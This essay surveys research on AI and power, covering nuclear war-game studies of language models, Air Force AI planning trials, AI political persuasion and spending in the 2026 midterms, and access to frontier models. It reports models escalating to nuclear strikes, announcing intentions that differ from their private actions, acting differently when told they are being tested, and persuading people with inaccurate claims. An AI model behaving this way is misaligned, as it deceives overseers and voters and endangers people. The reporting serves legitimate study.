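By some accounts, the language model inside Maven mostly summarised documents or helped officers use other software. Researchers have given language models much larger roles in war games, simulated conflicts in which players make the decisions of leaders and commanders. A model that plans well could strengthen its owner, but a leader who relies on its advice could end up acting on the model's preferences.

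### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. In each run, the same model controlled all eight nations, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences of their actions. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (no conflict, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

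They sorted actions into six categories of severity and gave category $x$ a score of

$$2^{x}-4,\qquad x=1,\dots,6$$

A peaceful action therefore scored −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60.

All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. When the game opened without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

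The average scores can be misleading because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the same peaceful opening, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violence, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions. The researchers had also given some nations the goal of changing the world order, which made conflict more likely.

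Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues later found similar escalation in 12 newer models. But without human players in the same game, it is hard to know how much escalation is unusual.

### Models and security experts in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 people from the armed forces, government, intelligence and universities. In a wargame, 48 teams of these experts advised a US president on a standoff between a US carrier group and a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, the teams had to plan a response after a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

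The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ from the experts' by a statistically significant amount. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets.

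The models sometimes responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices.

The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Lamparth and colleagues called this "farcical harmony" and expected better models to reduce it. A leader who replaced a council with such a simulation would lose the objections that make a council useful.

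### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
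2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. At least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Neither side ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

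Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out war.

A deadline changed who won:

| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
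| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When there was no deadline, its rivals took advantage of its restraint. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear attack on the last turn, while Gemini predicted a conventional one. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it look cautious. Payne notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

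The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, so a model that made a concession would usually lose territory. A large enough lead won the game. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that aggression was correlated with winning and that the accidents forced further escalation. The objection makes the 95% figure a weaker guide to what a model would advise a real president.

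It does not explain why models behaved differently under the same rules. In one open-ended scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. A commentary in War on the Rocks found Payne's paper more careful than most headlines about it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) ran another game in which AI led two nuclear states, and concluded that the cause of AI escalation is still unknown.

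### How the question changes the answer

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests only the final decision in a crisis. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent cannot retaliate, and a nuclear launch guarantees victory. The model is told that the leadership expects to win, and its instructions do not mention civilians. Touchent ran nine models 30 times for each combination of language and situation. Five launched in most runs in every language.

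The other models were more sensitive to language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Touchent then repeated the winning scenario with the English prompt, but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, up from 40% without that instruction, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

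In a much larger test, models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 2% of the time, although some threatened to in over 20% of answers.

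This is less at odds with Payne's result than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

$$1-0.98^{31}\approx 47\%$$

A model that almost never recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still use nuclear weapons in nearly half of such games. Payne's rules and crises that worsened each turn could explain much of the rest.

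Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often answered the same question differently when asked again. A model's five answers to an escalation question all matched only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in about 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. The researchers had no human answers to the same questions, so they could not tell whether experts would be more consistent.

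Telling models that they are being tested may also change how they behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated each of 32 versions of the situation ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it. The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

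Telling the models that they were being tested also changed which factors appeared to drive their answers. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers when the prompt did not mention a test, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers when it did. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. A general who asked the same question without mentioning a test might therefore get quite different advice from what safety testers saw. But Chupilkin told the models about the test outright, so the experiment does not show how often they would recognise one by themselves.

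A model might be more violent than in real use when it recognises a war game, and less violent when it recognises a safety test. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

Simulations also involve no real deaths. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggested that models may not understand stakes as people do. The absence of real deaths affects forecasts of real crises more than comparisons of models with human experts, such as Lamparth and colleagues', because the experts also know that nobody will die.

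Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games can expose a model's failures but cannot prove it safe. The risk of error grows when a language model also decides what happens next, as GPT-3.5 did in Rivera and colleagues' simulation. If that model wrongly writes that a blockade has frightened an enemy into surrender, the players will learn that blockades work.

### The Air Force's planning trials

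Deciding how to carry out a strike is a narrower task than deciding whether to threaten war, and easier to check. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI on the first kind of decision in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the later trials, the tools produced courses of action, or plans for using particular aircraft and weapons against a set of targets.

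In the first trial, new AI tools made a command staff's decision process seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The next two compared machines with people more directly:

| Trial | Human staff | AI tools | Plans that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Roughly the same for both, by the official account |
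| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% for people, 97% for the best AI tools |

The DASH-2 times in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* work out to 320 seconds per human plan and 0.8 seconds per AI plan, so the tools were 400 times faster. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the AI plans were viable and that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

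The official account from Air University was more favourable. It described the software as being as accurate as people and estimated that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts could be right, because human plans often fail too.

The DASH-3 figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It is unclear who judged whether the plans were viable, what standard they used and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but that does not establish who judged the plans in either trial. Colonel John Ohlund, who announced the DASH-3 figures,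 leads a team working on the Air Force's battle-management system, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. If five tools had scored 97%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the headline figure would be 97%, although the average would be only 71%. A workable plan may still be a bad one, for example if it gives aircraft enough fuel and the right weapons to destroy a target that nobody should attack.

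Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) during DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. A reviewer could easily overlook such errors in a plan that looks complete.

Even so, the results would give a commander good reason to delegate. Taken at face value, the DASH-3 figures mean that a commander who accepted plans without reading them would get an unworkable one 3% of the time from one of the best tools and 52% of the time from the staff. Checking the tool's plans would catch some of the unworkable ones, but it would use up much of the time the tool had saved.

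Software can also produce plans faster than an officer can review them. In DASH-2, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours for a single problem. The officer would probably let software choose which plans to show, and would then approve one without anyone having seen the plans the software left out.

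### Whether models help weaker armies

Developers had two weeks to build the DASH-2 tools. If such tools work as well elsewhere, an army with few experienced planners could cheaply obtain some of the skill it lacks. That would narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, contrary to the claim that AI concentrates power. But planning software needs accurate data about targets, fuel and available weapons, which a weak army may not have. A stronger army could also use the same tools to coordinate many more aircraft. Nobody has published a trial in which a weak staff with AI faced a strong staff with AI.

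The effect inside a country could be larger, because a leader with such software would no longer need officers to plan the use of force. That would remove one chance for people to refuse, although soldiers would still have to carry out the plan.

The crisis games are poor evidence that models would make good national leaders. Payne's models played only one another, under rules that rewarded escalation. A model that won by threatening nuclear war might do badly against a human leader who had allies, could negotiate in private or was willing to wait.

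### What happens when rivals use the same models

If many governments relied on a few models, their decisions might become alike. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models on questions about escalation. They found no such differences on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. Two governments that used different suppliers could therefore receive similar advice on one issue and conflicting advice on another.

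Using the same model as a rival would not make the rival easy to predict. Suppose a country runs the same crisis 1,000 times on that model, and the model recommends a nuclear threat in 200 of those runs. The country can estimate the chance of a threat at 20%, but does not know what the model will recommend to the rival today. The estimate could also be badly wrong if the rival gives the model different instructions, works in another language or faces a deadline.

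In Payne's simulation, games between two copies of the same model went very differently depending on the model. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use and finished in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40. Each pairing played only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. But if both sides took advice from a model that escalated readily, neither would be likely to get advice to hold back.

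### Whether people would overrule the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise on these decisions than to make them. Rivera and colleagues warned that leaders might come to carry out the advice "with minimal deliberation", in which case the model would in effect be making the decisions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

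The crisis experiments did not test how a model's advice affects human decision-makers. The studies by Rivera, Payne and Jensen and their colleagues included no human decision-makers, and the experts in Lamparth's study played without a model's advice. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments usually followed ChatGPT's wrong answers, but a team of experts who can argue with one another might be harder to mislead.

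Researchers could test how much a model influences human decisions by repeating the Taiwan game with a model as adviser. They would instruct it to recommend restraint to half the teams and force to the other half, and keep everything else the same. If the two groups made similar decisions, the experts would still be using their own judgement. If their decisions differed nearly as much as the advice, the model's advice would largely determine them, even though people approved every move.

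## Whether AI gives lasting advantage in elections and government

AI would concentrate political power only if it helped a campaign win votes in a way that rivals could not soon copy. Researchers have measured AI's influence on voters much more thoroughly than its influence on presidents and generals. In the largest study, almost 77,000 people discussed politics with language models set up to persuade them. The American midterm elections of November 2026 then gave campaigns a chance to use AI on a large scale.

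### How a campaign optimises

A campaign that uses strategic AI to win votes repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes many versions of a message.
2. The campaign shows each version to a sample of people and measures how much their support changes.
3. A statistical model estimates how likely each voter is to vote, whom they will support and how they will respond to a message.
4. The campaign spends money where it expects each dollar to add the most votes, then uses the results to improve the next round.

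Language models have made writing campaign messages almost free, but testing them still costs money. Suppose a campaign in an evenly divided state tests 20 messages on 1,000 people each. Chance shifts each result by about 1.6 percentage points. Even if all 20 messages are equally good, the apparent winner will typically look about 3 points better than the average. Testing each message on 10,000 people cuts that false lead to just under 1 point. A campaign that can afford 200,000 test subjects can therefore find small real differences that a poorer rival would miss.

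For the last step, the campaign compares two ways of improving its margin over a single opponent:

$$\text{persuasion: }2\,t_i\,\Delta_i\qquad\qquad\text{turnout: }(2s_i-1)\,\tau_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the chance that voter $i$ will vote, and $s_i$ is the chance that they support the candidate. A persuasive message raises their chance of supporting the candidate by $\Delta_i$, and a reminder raises their chance of voting by $\tau_i$. Persuasion counts double because a voter who switches sides adds a vote to one candidate and takes one from the other.

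Suppose a message to someone who is 80% likely to vote raises their chance of supporting the candidate by 1 percentage point. This adds an expected 0.016 votes to the candidate's margin. If a reminder to someone who is 90% likely to support the candidate raises their chance of voting by 3 points, it adds 0.024 votes. At $1 a contact, each extra vote of margin costs about $63 through persuasion and $42 through reminders, so the campaign should pay for the reminders first.

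### What the persuasion experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

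Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model rated highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

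Models persuaded people mainly by making a large number of factual claims. When the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. But the claims became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

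Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims overall. A campaign that optimises only for persuasion could therefore spread more falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie.

A second 2025 study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, more than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. After about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, and about a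 third of the overall effect remained more than a month later.

Newer models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

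AI could reduce a candidate's need for cooperation, since a campaign usually has to find people willing to argue for it. A candidate with few willing volunteers could use AI instead, at least in text messages. The experiments did not test canvassers on the doorstep or people talking to friends, who may be harder to replace.

### Why a campaign would achieve less

The experiments paid people to take part, and a campaign would first have to get voters to start a conversation. Averaged over everyone it invites, the lasting effect is roughly

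$$\text{share who talk}\times\text{immediate effect}\times\text{share that lasts}$$

If 2% of voters accept and the other figures match the American experiment, the average effect across all voters would be $0.02\times3.9\times\tfrac13$, or about 0.03 points, a month later. An advertisement with a quarter of the effect on each viewer would have the same average effect if 8% of voters saw it and its effect faded at the same rate. The 2% is only a guess, but the calculation shows why the number of voters a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

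A shift on a rating scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 still prefers the other candidate. The participants heard from one persuader at a time, while voters hear from both sides for months. Nature Asia points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear how people would respond in a real campaign.

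Some evidence suggests that the experiments still measured real persuasion. In the 2025 UK study, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they continued for seven on average. In the 2026 study, a small effect remained after five to ten months, which would be surprising if people had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign would do best to talk to people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly.

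Companies that run popular chatbots have the repeated contact that campaigns lack. If those chatbots favoured one side, even slightly, they could have more influence than any campaign's own software.

### What the 2026 midterms show

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The growth was from a very low starting point, since the figures imply that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska*), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of the total.

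Counts of this kind also miss much of what campaigns do with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and images that appeared to come from AI, and warned that its total was too low (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos the project had found by October carried no disclosure. If a campaign used AI to choose its audience and test its script but filmed a real actor, the ad would probably not count. The $187 million is better evidence that AI makes video cheaply than that it makes good strategic decisions.

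The gap between the parties seems to have come from choice more than access. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, noted that Republican ads used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters would hold such videos against Republicans, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026).

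Democrats had the means to use AI in their campaigns. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a progressive fund that had invested $50 million in campaign technology since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000. If one party leads because its rival has chosen not to use AI, that lead can disappear at the next election.

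It is also unclear whether the ads gave Republicans any advantage. The party suffered heavy losses, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points out that James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, Talarico's side had also paid for only 27% of the $96 million of advertising in that race in early October.

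These results are evidence against the idea that AI ads can easily win an election, but they do not show that the ads had no effect. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and a Republican could have gained 1 point from AI ads and still lost by 3. The ads might also have put voters off, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests. A campaign could measure the effect by showing the ads in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere.

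### What AI companies' money bought

AI companies and their investors also spent money to influence the rules for AI. Most of it went through two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

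| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at least $25 million | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

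The gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz appear in campaign filings that *Fortune* reviewed. The Brockmans' figure comes from News Times' *I got crushed* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections.

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat Bores, but not in favour of an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the race, but its preferred candidate lost.

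The industry did little better in the general election. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

This is evidence against a strong version of the first link in Carvalho's cycle, in which AI profits buy influence. The two networks had conflicting aims, so some of their money cancelled out, as did some of the political spending by Renaissance's executives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

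The networks also had aims beyond winning races. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it might make the winner more willing to listen to the network.

Spending can also discourage other politicians. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that some groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. A state legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill, and election results would not reveal that decision. A better test of the industry's influence is whether such bills become rarer or weaker, and whether Congress overrides existing state laws.

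Secrecy could make this influence harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Incumbents, challengers and cheap tools

AI may give incumbents a lasting advantage partly because established parties have years of records about who votes, who donates and who answers the phone. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data gathered during the 2026 campaign will help to direct future ads at very specific audiences. If each campaign improves the data for the next, the advantage could grow.

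The experiments suggest that this data does little to make a message more persuasive. In the 2025 UK study, giving models personal information about participants increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to individuals were not clearly better than a generic one. But voter records still help a campaign decide whom to contact. Even a well-written reminder is wasted on someone who always votes, and a campaign needs good records to identify those people.

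Cheap AI tools help challengers more with making ads than with showing them. Suppose an incumbent has $10 million, a challenger has $1 million, and each wants 20 ads. At $20,000 an ad, each spends $400,000 on production. The incumbent then has $9.6 million left to show the ads and the challenger has $600,000, a ratio of 16 to 1. If AI cuts the cost to $500 an ad, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. It cannot fall much further, because the incumbent still has ten times as much money.

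AI helps challengers most when they don't have to pay for attention, such as when people share a video because they like it. Free models soon catch up, so the incumbent's lead in software may not last long, but winning even one election brings the powers of office.

Governments also have the advantage of public money. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) lists $3.5 million of US government spending on ads that promoted the Trump administration. That is about 0.05% of the $7 billion total, so it can hardly have decided the midterms. A ruling party that used the state's data and budget in this way would be much harder to beat in a country with weaker courts and fewer private donors.

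### Who decides when governments use AI

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement, the process of choosing companies for government contracts. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama planned to move decisions about contracts from ministries to Diella in stages and promised this would end corruption in procurement. The government did not explain how people would oversee the system.

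The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, although its title suggests that a machine took over a minister's job. People also have to decide what such a system should look for. If one company's bid for a contract scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and another's scores 70 and 90, the winner depends on how much weight people give to price and quality.

| Weight on price | Weight on quality | First company | Second company |
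|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 81 | 76 |
| 60% | 40% | 78 | 78 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 | 80 |

A small change in the weights changes the winner, so whoever sets them after seeing the bids can choose the company. If ministry officials had been taking bribes, moving the decision away from them could save a lot of money, but it would also remove officials who might refuse to favour a well-connected company. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into alleged bid-rigging. The allegations were against people, not the software, and they show why the people who run such a system still need oversight.

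Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, used AI much more modestly. In August 2025 he told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, for example on what others had done. His spokesman said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT."

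Kristersson could ignore the answers, and voters could still hold him responsible for what he did, so his case is weak evidence of AI displacing human decision-makers. But nobody outside his office could tell whether a chatbot had changed his mind or left out an option he would have preferred.

AI can affect policy advice without officials choosing to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review a computer system that is used to help penalise welfare recipients. The report cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After an academic outside the government noticed the errors, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to a partial refund. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

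| Case | Who chose to use AI | Who could refuse its output | Who answered for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Rama | Unclear, because the government did not explain the oversight | Rama, under the president's decree |
| Kristersson's second opinions | Kristersson | Kristersson | Kristersson, to parliament and voters |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte | Deloitte and the department, but neither caught the errors in time | Deloitte, through the refund |

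The Australian case comes closest to AI displacing human decision-makers, although people wrote, sold and accepted the report. The department had the authority to reject it but did not know it had a reason to. It could have found out by checking the references.

Routine use by officials could matter more than any of these cases. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial did not measure judgement, so it cannot show whether officials drafted the same policies faster or began to accept different ones. Researchers could find out by giving officials the same policy problem with and without AI, then comparing the options they consider, the one they recommend and how well they can defend it.

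## Who can use the strongest systems and who can withdraw them

Britain's civil servants, Sweden's prime minister and the American officers who use Maven all rely on AI that private companies supply and could change or withdraw. The claim that AI concentrates power depends on only a few having access to the best systems, because an advantage that every rival can buy or copy does not entrench anyone's power.

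Open-weight models are the main way around a supplier's refusal. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computers can keep and run a copy. Providers cannot then change or shut down that copy, as The Decoder notes.

### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a public closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

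These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow each day until someone publishes a better open model. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

Open models were further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, against 171 for the best closed models, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

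A single test can give a very different result. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the three-month estimate may be too low.

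These figures measure how far behind a customer would fall if every closed supplier refused to serve it. They don't apply to two rivals who can both pay for the best closed model, because the gap between them is zero.

### Models the public cannot use

Public comparisons measure how far open models lag from the day a company releases its model, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, people who rely on open models are seven months behind the company's own staff.

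In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but described the practical gain in finding them as less certain. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. In October no open model had yet matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

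The early access was meant for defence, where a few months can matter a great deal. Suppose a bank needs four months to find and repair the flaws in its software, and attackers can download an equally good model after six. With access from the first day, the bank finishes two months before the attackers start. Waiting two months for the public version removes that margin, even if the version's safeguards keep attackers from using it in the meantime. Anthropic's choice of partners therefore affected who could protect themselves in time. Z.ai made a similar choice in August, when it first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

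The gap may since have grown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Doing so would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, although the motive would be caution and not a plot. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

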